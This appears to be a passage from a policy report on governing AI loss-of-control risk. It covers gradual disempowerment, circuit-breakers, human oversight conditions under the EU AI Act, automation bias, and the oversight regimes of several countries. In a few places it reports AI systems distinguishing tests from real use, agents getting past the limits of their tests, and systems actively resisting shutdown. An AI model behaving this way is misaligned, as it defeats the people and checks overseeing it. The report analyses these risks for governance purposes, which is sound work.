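Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, describe a danger that builds up slowly and is then released quickly. Organisations give AI systems more important tasks, wider permissions and fewer human checks. Each step looks reasonable, but society eventually reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which a misaligned system or even an ordinary malfunction could lead to loss of control. They argue on theoretical grounds that society is very likely to face such a threat eventually,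 but they don't estimate the probability of particular scenarios.

Vulnerability may build up without causing any harm to report. But regulators could measure exposure, for example by counting the power stations that let an AI agent change settings without a person's approval. A government that expected sudden harm could then look for gradual warnings by tracking exposure as well as damage.

Officials would also have to know what to look for. Stix and colleagues found no common definition of loss of control in writing about AI or in older industries. In aviation alone, the term can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can't command a drone. Without an agreed definition, they warn, officials may miss early signs of actual loss of control and raise false alarms about lesser faults.

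### Slow harm that nobody corrects

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risks with accumulative ones. In an accumulative scenario, many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, insecurity and the erosion of trust, weaken a society's institutions and reinforce one another. Eventually a shock that the society could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. People may notice each of the smaller harms without recognizing their combined effect.

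Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument in 2025 about what they call gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies have had to take some account of ordinary people's interests because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems take over enough of these roles, institutions will have less need of people and less reason to serve them. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or even malfunctioning, through decisions as ordinary as a company replacing its accountants with software to cut costs.

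Such a process could take decades, but even that may not leave enough time to respond, because the terms on the right of the inequality can grow too. Detecting a change takes longer when it never produces an accident, deciding takes longer when many powerful organisations benefit from the change, and acting takes longer as people lose skills. A tax office that could go back to manual assessment within a month today might need years once it had let its assessors go and nobody was training new ones.

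Doctors have watched antibiotic resistance develop for some eighty years. The harm is slow and visible in many small cases, but it has continued because each prescription usually helps the patient who receives it. Gradual disempowerment would follow the same pattern, and it would be harder to correct because the people who wanted to correct it would lose influence as it progressed.

Existing instruments mostly do not cover harm of this kind. Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a "single incident". A thousand incidents that each injured one person would not qualify, however similar their causes. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their playbook because it is too uncertain. This is understandable, since a loss of influence cannot be reported as an incident. But it means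 that the slowest harms get little of the attention meant for loss of control.

Sceptics reply that societies have adapted to many technologies that took over human work, and that voters may notice they are losing influence and object. Advocates of the theory answer that earlier machines replaced particular skills, so institutions still needed people for everything else. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how much human work AI will eventually do, which neither can settle by pointing to the past.

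### Harm that moves elsewhere

In the December 2025 white paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz questions whether regulators can trace harm to particular AI systems. Regulators who sort systems by risk tend to assume that they can list the harms in advance, that the same causes will keep producing the same effects, and that the rules won't change how people behave. Paz thinks these assumptions fail for AI because developers, users, markets and regulators all react to one another. Their interactions can cause harm even when no single component is at fault.

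Harm can also move. If the rules for "high-risk" systems are expensive to follow, a company may split a product into parts that each fall below the threshold, or leave the risky step to its customers. The regulator then sees more compliance and fewer incidents in the area it is watching, while the harm continues elsewhere. A fall in reported harm can therefore be misleading, which undermines the claim that people can see harm when it begins.

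Paz offers reasoning and general patterns, not measurements, so governments can't use the white paper to estimate how often harm moves in this way. Paz wants regulators to treat each rule as an experiment, monitor its effects and revise it. But the paper also describes long-delayed effects and irreversible changes, and monitoring and revision don't help with those unless regulators can anticipate them. Paz's suggestion that governments simulate policies before adopting them is useful here because they can find harmful effects without causing them, though a simulation can reveal only the interactions that its designers thought to include.

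### Giving institutions more time

A government that doubts the gradual-harm premise can try to respond faster or to make harm take longer to become irreversible.

Gruetzemacher proposes "circuit-breakers" for accidental loss of control, such as a runaway interaction between AI agents. These are automatic cut-offs installed in advance, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too far. They cut decision time almost to zero because people have already decided when to act. Against a system that actively resists, he recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks or electricity supplies, because an intelligent opponent would adapt to a fixed cut-off.

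The extreme measures could themselves be catastrophic. Cutting off power would stop life-support equipment and much else, and officials who expected such losses might hesitate for too long. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to strengthen food, medicine and power supplies now, so that a shutdown would do less harm. He also wants energy systems to have physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. Precautions like these could make recovery possible, though very expensive, in some situations where it would otherwise be impossible.

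Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves detection out of his framework, which limits what it can do about slow harm. He counts gradual disempowerment as a form of accidental loss of control. A stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, but it is hard to say what measurement should trigger a circuit-breaker after twenty years of growing dependence on AI.

### The case for waiting, and the evidence dilemma

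Governments also have good reasons not to regulate early. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations. If the EU had enacted the first draft immediately, its main AI law would have had no dedicated rules for the kind of system that soon became the most important.

Early rules can also be too demanding. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and places excessive requirements on high-risk systems. Raposo also finds little to praise in the postponement, because the EU gained time without fixing the law. If that is right, waiting is useful only when legislators use the time to learn what works and change the rules accordingly.

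Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long. It arises because AI capabilities are growing rapidly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. They consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will have slowed, continued at its current rate or accelerated dramatically. Waiting would do little harm in the first case and could do a great deal in the last, but governments have to choose before they know which case they face. The review makes no policy recommendations, so it can't be cited as endorsing either early action or waiting.

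People who argue for waiting usually assume that evidence will improve. It probably will for common harms such as fraud, where there are more cases to study each year. Improvement is less certain for loss of control, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A government that waited three years for better test results might therefore get more results with less reason to trust them.

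People who favour early action often point out that a legislature can repeal a bad rule but can't reverse some harms. This is a good argument when the harm really is irreversible, but a premature rule does lasting damage too. Companies build their products around it, officials build careers on enforcing it, and patients may never get a treatment that someone would otherwise have developed. How much weight each side deserves depends on how likely and how severe the irreversible harm is, and experts disagree about both.

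Some measures avoid part of the dilemma because they produce evidence while imposing few restrictions. California's legislators described SB 53 partly as a way to build a "robust and transparent evidence environment". But the evidence will reach outsiders slowly, because individual incident reports are exempt from public records requests and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028.

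A legislature could also pass a stricter rule now that takes effect only when a chosen measurement of AI capability reaches a set level. The Commission originally planned to start the high-risk rules in a similar way, based on the readiness of standards rather than AI capability. The rule would start sooner if AI improved quickly and might never start if progress stalled. Choosing the measurement would be the hard part. On TasteVal, a measure of efficiency would have shown rapid acceleration since December 2025, while a measure of the quality of the final results would have shown none, for the same models on the same tasks.

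## The assumption that someone is able to oversee AI

Most plans for AI give somebody the job of watching it. That may be the clerk who uses a system, the company that bought it, the company that built it, an auditor or a government office. To oversee a system means to supervise it and be able to act on what one finds. The oversight premise holds only if whoever has the job meets four conditions:

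- Knowledge: they understand the system and the situation well enough to recognise trouble and know what would help.
- Authority: they have the permission and the practical means to correct the system, stop it or undo its effects.
- Time: they can pay attention for long enough to notice the trouble, decide and act.
- Motive: they want to do the job properly, and doing it doesn't cost them too much.

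A person overseeing an AI system must be able to recognise its errors, have the authority to intervene, have enough time to monitor it, and not be penalised for false alarms. If any one of these conditions isn't met, the overseer will eventually fail to prevent harm, even if the other three are. Small weaknesses in each condition also add up. If an overseer met each one 90% of the time, and the lapses were independent, all four would hold only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

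*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives a very similar set of conditions from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. It lists "self-control" instead of time, meaning that the overseer is alert and free enough to carry out a decision. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars through an uneventful night may not be. The paper treats time pressure as undermining knowledge and power. In the list above, "time" covers both the minutes available and the attention to use them.

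Tasks differ in how much of each condition they require. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a worker beside a factory robot might need a stop button, while a university admissions officer might only need to be able to disregard the software's recommendation.

### The individual operator under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the best-known rule that relies on individual overseers. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and will apply to the first of them from December 2027. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The developer can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The person assigned to oversight must be in a position to:

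1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
2. stay aware of the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, known as automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match can do particular harm in these areas.

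The list covers knowledge and authority well but doesn't guarantee overseers enough time. A recruiter with eight seconds per applicant could have all five abilities on paper. Sterz and colleagues found little in the Act that corresponds directly to motive. The Act regulates actions more than intentions, though its large fines give companies a reason to comply. They also note that the list doesn't mention a system's inputs. A bank clerk who knows exactly what a credit score means may still accept a wrong one if the system used another customer's salary.

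Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the developer's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. The developer controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer decides each overseer's caseload, training and accountability for mistakes, which also affect the bias. They see a considerable risk that developers will treat the duty as a requirement to print a warning. The duty would also be difficult to enforce, because one wrong decision doesn't prove bias, and for many decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased answer would have been. They want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI and to hold both developers and deployers accountable.

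### Evidence that people oversee algorithms badly

Article 14 rests on the belief that a properly equipped person can catch a system's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined this belief in 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green then compared the policies' expectations of people with research on how people behave.

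In one experiment he cites, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) had participants monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had help from a computer that was very reliable but not perfect, and they did worse than those without it. They missed events when the computer failed to alert them, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted instruments that were always right.

Green reports similar problems outside the laboratory. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly override algorithmic risk scores, but typically for the worse. They often detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

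The usual remedies have had disappointing results. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green attributes this to a basic mismatch, in which an organisation adopts a system because it outperforms the staff and then asks the same staff to check its work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation", and it gets worse as AI improves.

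Green also argues that requiring human oversight can do harm by making people feel safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a defendant's risk score at sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that must never change a sentence, and if a score may change one, judges have to rely on their discretion to catch its errors.

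He would make agencies responsible instead. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it was suitable and show evidence that the planned human oversight worked. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had approval. This would help with the time condition, because people would look for the main problems before the system went into use, when nobody was waiting for a decision.

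### When human oversight works

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but they don't think it justifies giving up on human oversight. Operators sometimes catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate overrode many mistakes by the software that advises them. Green also mentions this case but considers it outweighed by other findings.

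Better design can also help. In one method, the machine produces a short list of answers that contains the right one with a known probability. If the list has only one answer, the machine uses it; otherwise, a person chooses from the list. On some tasks, people who choose from such a list are more accurate than people who may choose any answer. Another method, which Green also finds promising, has people form their own judgment before they see the machine's advice.

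Employers can give overseers more time per case by choosing which cases they see. Suppose a benefits office makes 200 decisions a day and a proper check takes six minutes. Checking them all would take 20 hours, so one person would approve most of them unread. If software picks out the 30 most doubtful cases, the checks take three hours. But the office then relies on the software to recognise doubtful cases, and a person may never see a wrong decision that the software rated as certain.

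Employers also influence overseers' motives. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates. If the software ranks some people unfairly low, correcting it means inviting candidates who look worse on paper, so the two duties conflict. Overseers may also let an error stand if they have to write a report each time they override the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the same four conditions to user interfaces and stresses that overseers must stay motivated and attentive as well as informed.

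Much of the research Green relies on concerns software that gives a person a score or recommendation to accept or reject. Someone assigned to stop rare disasters could be worth having even if they slightly lowered the average quality of ordinary decisions, but people are especially bad at staying alert for things that almost never happen. The evidence supports giving people tasks they have proved able to do, and counts against strategies that mention "human oversight" without saying what the human will do.

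### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind it.

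Green describes a case in Detroit where police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. All three companies that had produced the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

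Green acknowledges that the detective could have investigated more carefully, so the detective, though blamed, had some control. Sterz and colleagues consider overseers morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have enough knowledge, power over the outcome and self-control. By this standard, a government that names an overseer without ensuring these conditions assigns blame without reducing the risk.

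### Users of AI agents in China

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued guidelines under which users should keep "ultimate decision-making authority" over the autonomous actions of AI agents. Users should also know about these actions. The guidelines, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full, call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions it may make by itself. They do not have the force of law, as Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) explains.

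Users have a good motive to watch an agent that handles their own money and files, but they are less likely to have the time, because people use agents to avoid paying attention. It is also unclear how anyone can have the final say over a decision that an agent makes by itself. If the user approves each action beforehand, the agent isn't acting autonomously. If the user can only object afterwards, the action has to be reversible. A user can usually rebook a hotel room that the agent cancelled, but can't undo an email it sent to every customer.

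Widespread adoption will also give the final say over AI agents to many people with no technical knowledge. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official cites a government target of over 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027. The same official lists privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control" among the risks of agents.

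The guidelines also give responsibility to others besides users. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and can require registration, testing and product recalls. Oversight of everyday and office uses depends more on companies' self-assessments and on the platforms that distribute agents. Developers are also meant to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Users are therefore most exposed in everyday uses, where mistakes will usually be smaller.

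Geopolitechs adds that many Chinese experts find American fears of runaway agents overstated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, or shut it down. Such limits are a sensible answer to the lack of time, since a user who sets a spending limit once is protected without having to watch every purchase. But they only work if agents can't get past them, and in the summer of 2026 several agents got past the limits of their tests.

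### Deployers, and whether more rules mean less control

A company or public body that deploys AI can hire more staff, change their workload or stop using a system, which its employees can't do. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. However, a hospital that buys diagnostic software may know very little about the model. If it bought the software to save staff time, it also has a reason not to spend that time on checking.

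One response would be to add more rules, but Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that this could leave organisations with less control. The paper distinguishes the visible apparatus of governance, such as committees and policies, from the actual ability to change what a system does. It proposes four ways in which the first could grow while the second shrinks:

- Authority gets divided. In a bank that uses AI for lending, the technology, compliance, legal, data and operations teams might each be responsible for part of the system, with nobody in charge of the whole.
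- Governance becomes symbolic, as when an ethics committee has no power of veto.
- Control moves to suppliers, who can change a model without the bank fully seeing what they have done, while the bank stays accountable for the results.
- Authority becomes paralysed, because staff have to take a problem through so many procedures that nobody acts in time.

Frimpong presents this argument as a theory for others to test and offers no measurements, though it is plausible and most people who have worked in a large organisation will recognise some of it. Companies also buy AI from suppliers because it is cheaper than building their own, so regulation can't be the only cause of that dependence. Dividing authority can also be useful. The EU requires two people to confirm a biometric match so that one careless person can't cause an arrest.

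Regulators could use a drill to test the hypothesis that a new rule can weaken control over AI systems. Before and after the rule takes effect, they could report an invented fault to a sample of banks and time how long each takes to suspend its system. If the average rose from two hours to two days, the rule would have made control worse, even if the paperwork looked good. Until someone runs this test, the hypothesis is a reason to write rules that put a named person in charge of stopping a system, rather than a reason to avoid rules.

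### Developers and their auditors

Governments assign most of the oversight of the most advanced models to the developer. Loss of control is one of the four "systemic risks" that developers must assess under the EU's code of practice, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Stix and colleagues add that developers must also reduce this risk.

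American states have taken a similar approach. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the New York law with those of California and Illinois. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). At the federal level, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Six companies have since agreed to deadlines for carrying it out, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

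| Instrument | Who oversees | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Developers of the most advanced models | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
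| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large developers and, from 2028, independent auditors | Duties similar to New York's, plus a yearly audit |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, with outside auditors | Form internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |

Developers are a good place to start because they know more about their models than anyone else does, even if they don't know enough, and they can halt training or withdraw a model that runs on their own computers. Their weaknesses are time and motive, since a company that delays a model for another month of tests may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. California's whistleblower protection helps because it doesn't rely on the company's motive. An engineer who thinks the managers are hiding a danger can report it with less fear of losing their job.

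Auditors are supposed to be more independent, but that is harder if the developer chooses and pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and many bonds with excellent ratings turned out to be nearly worthless. An auditor who visits once a year may also find that the company has replaced the model twice since the last visit. Under the accord, the companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. The first auditors may therefore start work before they know which standards to apply.

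An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company kept its promises, for example by asking for the results of the tests in its safety framework. Checking whether a model will stay under control is much harder because test results may not hold outside the laboratory, as Uuk and colleagues found. They want independent evaluators who can change their methods as models change. Even a skilled evaluator may have no power beyond writing a report, so someone else has to act on it.

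China also leaves room for outside checks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Chinese standards let developers commission third-party safety assessments, and they envisage outside bodies and researchers testing open models. China hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. Researchers can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission, which gives them better access than many auditors have. But if they find something dangerous, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

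### The state as overseer

Legislators can give a government powers that auditors lack. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals in the American Congress that would do so, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator within the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

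Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Companies would keep more freedom, but the regulator would have no binding standard for deciding whether a model was dangerous enough to block. A company that disagreed with its decision could argue that it had broken no rule.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would give the regulator time to examine the model before it reaches the market, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove harm afterward. However, a check before release comes too late for problems that arise while a company is developing a model or using it internally.

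The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn about problems earlier. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, giving them a stronger motive to prevent such actions. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, giving overseers more time. The draft addresses all four conditions, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

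Whichever bill passed, the regulator would need staff who understand the models, and AI companies can usually pay such people far more than it can. The regulator might also be reluctant to block a company's models if the government wants to win an AI race or uses those models in its own departments. Evaluators inside companies might come to see problems as the company does, as inspectors in other industries sometimes have.

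A badly defined task would waste whatever knowledge the regulator had. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. The bill's definition of these scenarios, which Stix and colleagues reproduce, includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes five paragraphs when the user asked for two. Officials who had to treat every such case as a loss of control would have little time for the serious ones.

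### Governments that depend on foreign developers

Most governments are "model takers", with little say in how foreign companies train their models. These governments' strategies and guidance show whom they expect to oversee AI.

Singapore mostly relies on the organisations that deploy AI. Under its non-binding framework for AI agents, which three government bodies updated in May 2026, organisations should assess an agent's risks, limit its access to tools and data, and make people accountable for it. They should also test agents before using them, monitor them afterwards, and teach end users how to oversee them. The risk factors Hogan Lovells lists include whether an agent's actions are reversible, which the Chinese guidelines leave open.

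This approach is practical for a country that can't control how developers build models. A shipping company in Singapore can keep an agent away from its payment system however the developer trained it. But the company still relies on the developer for anything it can't see, such as whether the agent behaves differently when it's being tested. For AI services that cross borders, ETHOS looks to international cooperation, though it considers a single global model of governance highly unlikely in the near future.

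On 1 May 2026, Australia's cybersecurity agency and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts published guidance on adopting AI agents. The agencies recommend giving agents as few permissions as possible, introducing them in phases, keeping logs, and having a person approve the riskier actions. Here too, the deployer oversees the AI. The guidance shows what an Australian organisation can do without a foreign developer's help. Because it is security advice and not a national strategy, it doesn't show that the Australian government expects nothing of developers.

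South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies with no office in the country to appoint a local representative, which gives officials someone to contact and, if necessary, fine. South Korea's AI Safety Institute, unlike its American counterpart, covers loss of control, but most leading developers are American. If the institute found a serious fault in one of their models, it would still depend on the company or the United States government to correct it.

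The EU has more influence because companies want to sell there. Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the law to developers that offer systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the developers are based. This gives countries such as Portugal and Latvia far more authority than they could have alone. But barring a company from selling a model in Europe doesn't stop it from training or using the model in Texas. If people lost control of the model, the effects might still reach Europe.

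### How the parties compare

Several overseers can sometimes make up for one another's weaknesses. An engineer at the developer might notice a fault in a model, an auditor might confirm it, and a regulator might order the developer to withdraw the model. But the information has to pass from one to the next, and each step takes time. If the developer doesn't report the fault, the regulator may not learn about it.

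The table shows how each party typically stood at the end of 2026. These are broad judgements, and a particular hospital or regulator may do much better or worse.

| Party | Knowledge | Authority | Time | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual operator | Knows the case, but often not the system | Can usually override one output | Often short, and attention fades | Usually good, unless overriding brings trouble |
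| Deployer | Knows its own work, but sees little of the supplier's model | Can stop using the system | Depends on staffing | Mixed, since checking reduces the savings |
| Developer | The best available, but incomplete | Wide over models on its own computers, little over downloaded copies | Limited by competition | Mixed, since safety can cost sales |
| Outside auditor | Depends on access | Usually only to report | Periodic visits | Weaker if the developer pays |
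| State where the developer is based | Depends on skilled staff and on what companies disclose | Potentially wide, but often not yet in law | Slow to legislate | Divided between safety and winning the race |
| Other states | Little without the developer's help | Over sale and use at home | Often learn of problems late | Strong, unless they fear losing access to the best models |

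## Sociotechnical imaginaries and how strategies build them

The governments of China, France and the United States disagree about much, but their plans for AI all depend on people staying in control of it. Researchers who study science and society explain such agreement partly by the futures that officials imagine and invite others to help build. Their main concept is the sociotechnical imaginary, a widely shared vision, supported by institutions, of a desirable future reached through science and technology.

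### What the concept means

Jasanoff and Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" in *Containing the Atom* (2009) because researchers had paid little attention to how governments and other institutions outside science promote technology. They first used it for the visions that nations form around their own projects. In 2015 Jasanoff widened the definition to "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Richter explains in *Negotiating the future of AI* (2026) that researchers now also study the visions of companies, scientific communities and other organised groups.

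Under this definition, a minister's private hope for robot nurses doesn't count, because it isn't collectively held. Nor does a fashion that fades before any ministry has budgeted for it, because it isn't institutionally stabilised. "Publicly performed" means that people act the vision out where others can see it, for example by opening a research centre or hosting a summit. Bacchi (2022) notes in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR exploring connections* that Jasanoff drew on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who described how an idea can start with a few influential thinkers and end up shaping how a whole society sees itself.

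For example, in 2005 the South Korean public learned that Hwang Woo-suk, a celebrated scientist, had fabricated results in his work on cloned human embryos. In one poll, nearly 70% still wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the "indigenous technology" to produce such embryos. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling argue in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy* that people judged the fraud in light of a hope that Korean technology would secure the nation's economic future, rather than simply overlooking it.

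Several neighbouring concepts are easy to confuse with imaginaries. The examples below all concern AI in hospitals.

| Concept | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A claim about what will happen | AI will read most X-rays by 2035 |
| Frame | A way of presenting an issue that stresses some parts of it | A newspaper treats medical AI as a matter of waiting times and hardly mentions privacy |
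| Myth | A story that gives people hope or meaning, whether or not it is true | One day a machine will end all disease |
| Ideology | A general set of beliefs about how society should work | Private companies run hospitals better than the state does |
| Expectation | A belief about what a technology will do, which attracts money and effort | Investors fund a company because they think its software will outperform doctors |
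| Sociotechnical imaginary | A shared vision of a good society reached through technology, with institutions behind it | A government trains nurses, builds clinics and changes the law so that AI can bring specialist care to every village |

Imaginaries are both descriptive and prescriptive, as Jasanoff and colleagues put it, because they concern futures that people think they can and should reach. A forecast need not be prescriptive, since a forecaster can predict a flood without recommending one. Because an imaginary is also a goal, people can keep it after a forecast fails. If a government expects AI to read many X-rays by 2035 and it reads few, the government may just move the date to 2045.

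Frames are mostly a matter of communication. The Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard describes imaginaries as less explicit than frames and less tied to a single issue, and finds that the state often uses its power to support them. Myths, by contrast, don't need state institutions or funding. The media scholar Vincent Mosco calls them "neither true nor false, but living or dead". Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) borrow this phrase in *Talking AI into Being*, their study of AI strategies.

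Imaginaries are hardest to distinguish from the expectations that sociologists study. With both, a promise about a technology attracts support and then becomes something its makers have to deliver. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*, on the website Futures Garden, notes that Jasanoff separates imaginaries from ideologies, policies and plans but does not discuss concepts of expectation. The two are usually distinguished by scope, since an expectation may concern only how well a product will work, while an imaginary includes the society that people hope to build with it. *Shaping the future*, by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, lists the relations between these concepts among the matters that still need work.

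The concept helps explain why an assumption can go unstated. If officials picture a future in which AI brings a specialist to every village, they are already picturing a system that does what the nurse asks, so they don't think to list this as a condition. But researchers could find an imaginary behind almost any policy, and Richter acknowledges that the concept remains vague in practice and that studies apply it in very different ways. It therefore cannot replace the negation test.

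### Nuclear power in the United States and South Korea

Jasanoff and Kim compared how the United States and South Korea developed and regulated nuclear power. People in both countries had long connected the technology with the nation, but in very different ways. American officials presented the state as the responsible regulator of a technology that might escape its makers' control and needed "containment". South Korean officials presented the state as a developer and spoke of "atoms for development". They imported nuclear technology and made it part of the country's scientific and political life.

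The notes to *Containing the Atom* give examples from South Korea and the United States. In 1972 President Park Chung Hee issued an authoritarian constitution with a new article on encouraging science and technology to help the national economy. In 1975 South Korean law limited liability for a nuclear accident to 3 billion won, then about $6.2 million. Even after increases in 1987 and 2001, the limit was far below the American total of $10 billion. A low limit suits a government that wants companies to build power stations, although the American government capped liability too. American officials also worried about containment after the fuel was spent, and planned permanent markers at a waste site in New Mexico to keep people in the distant future from digging there by accident.

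The two governments responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to spreading anti-nuclear protest. Jasanoff and Kim attribute this to the two imaginaries. Other differences probably mattered too. South Korea was poorer for much of the period, had little fuel of its own and spent many years under authoritarian rule. A comparison of two countries can't fully separate the effect of a shared vision from that of these conditions.

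The nuclear case shows that officials can call a technology dangerous and still assume that people can control it. Talk of "containment", for example, assumes that the danger can be contained. The American vision of nuclear power arguably relied on control more openly than the South Korean one did, because the state's main contribution was to control the technology. A warning about AI in a national strategy is therefore not evidence that its drafters doubt AI can be controlled.

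A country doesn't necessarily imagine every technology in the same way. With AI, South Korea and the United States have partly reversed roles, since South Korea's AI Safety Institute covers loss of control and the American plan of 2025 is mainly about winning a race.

### How four governments described AI

Bareis and Katzenbach studied how China, the United States, France and Germany wrote about AI. They looked for documents that the sitting government had published as AI strategy between 2016 and 2020 and that contained at least some policy measures. The earliest of the 14 they used dates from July 2017. They also included one American text from June 2021, because Joe Biden had recently become president. The documents vary in type and include China's 2017 development plan, a speech by President Emmanuel Macron, a French web page, a report on a White House summit and the summary of an American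 defence strategy.

The researchers first read everything closely, ignoring which country it came from, and noted the themes that kept returning. They then grouped the themes into four building blocks and examined how these fit together into a story. They concentrated on the structure of the argument and paid less attention to the measures. The building blocks are:

- **Inevitability.** Leaders describe AI either as a complete break with the past or as the latest in a line of great achievements. Chinese planners wrote that AI would "profoundly change human society and life". Michael Kratsios, an adviser to President Trump, recalled how American oil had fuelled the world's industries and American medicine had conquered diseases. In both versions AI seems to arrive by itself, and people can only adapt.
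- **Necessity.** The country must adopt AI because its rivals will. German officials warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". The American defence department predicted that failure to adopt AI would weaken alliances and lower living standards.
- **Uncertainty.** Leaders then list hopes and dangers without claiming to know which will come true. Kratsios spoke of new industries "we can't yet imagine".
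- **Leadership.** Since the outcome is open, somebody has to take charge. Chinese planners called for strong organisation and "a spirit of hammering nails". Macron told his audience that they could count on him to build a European renaissance.

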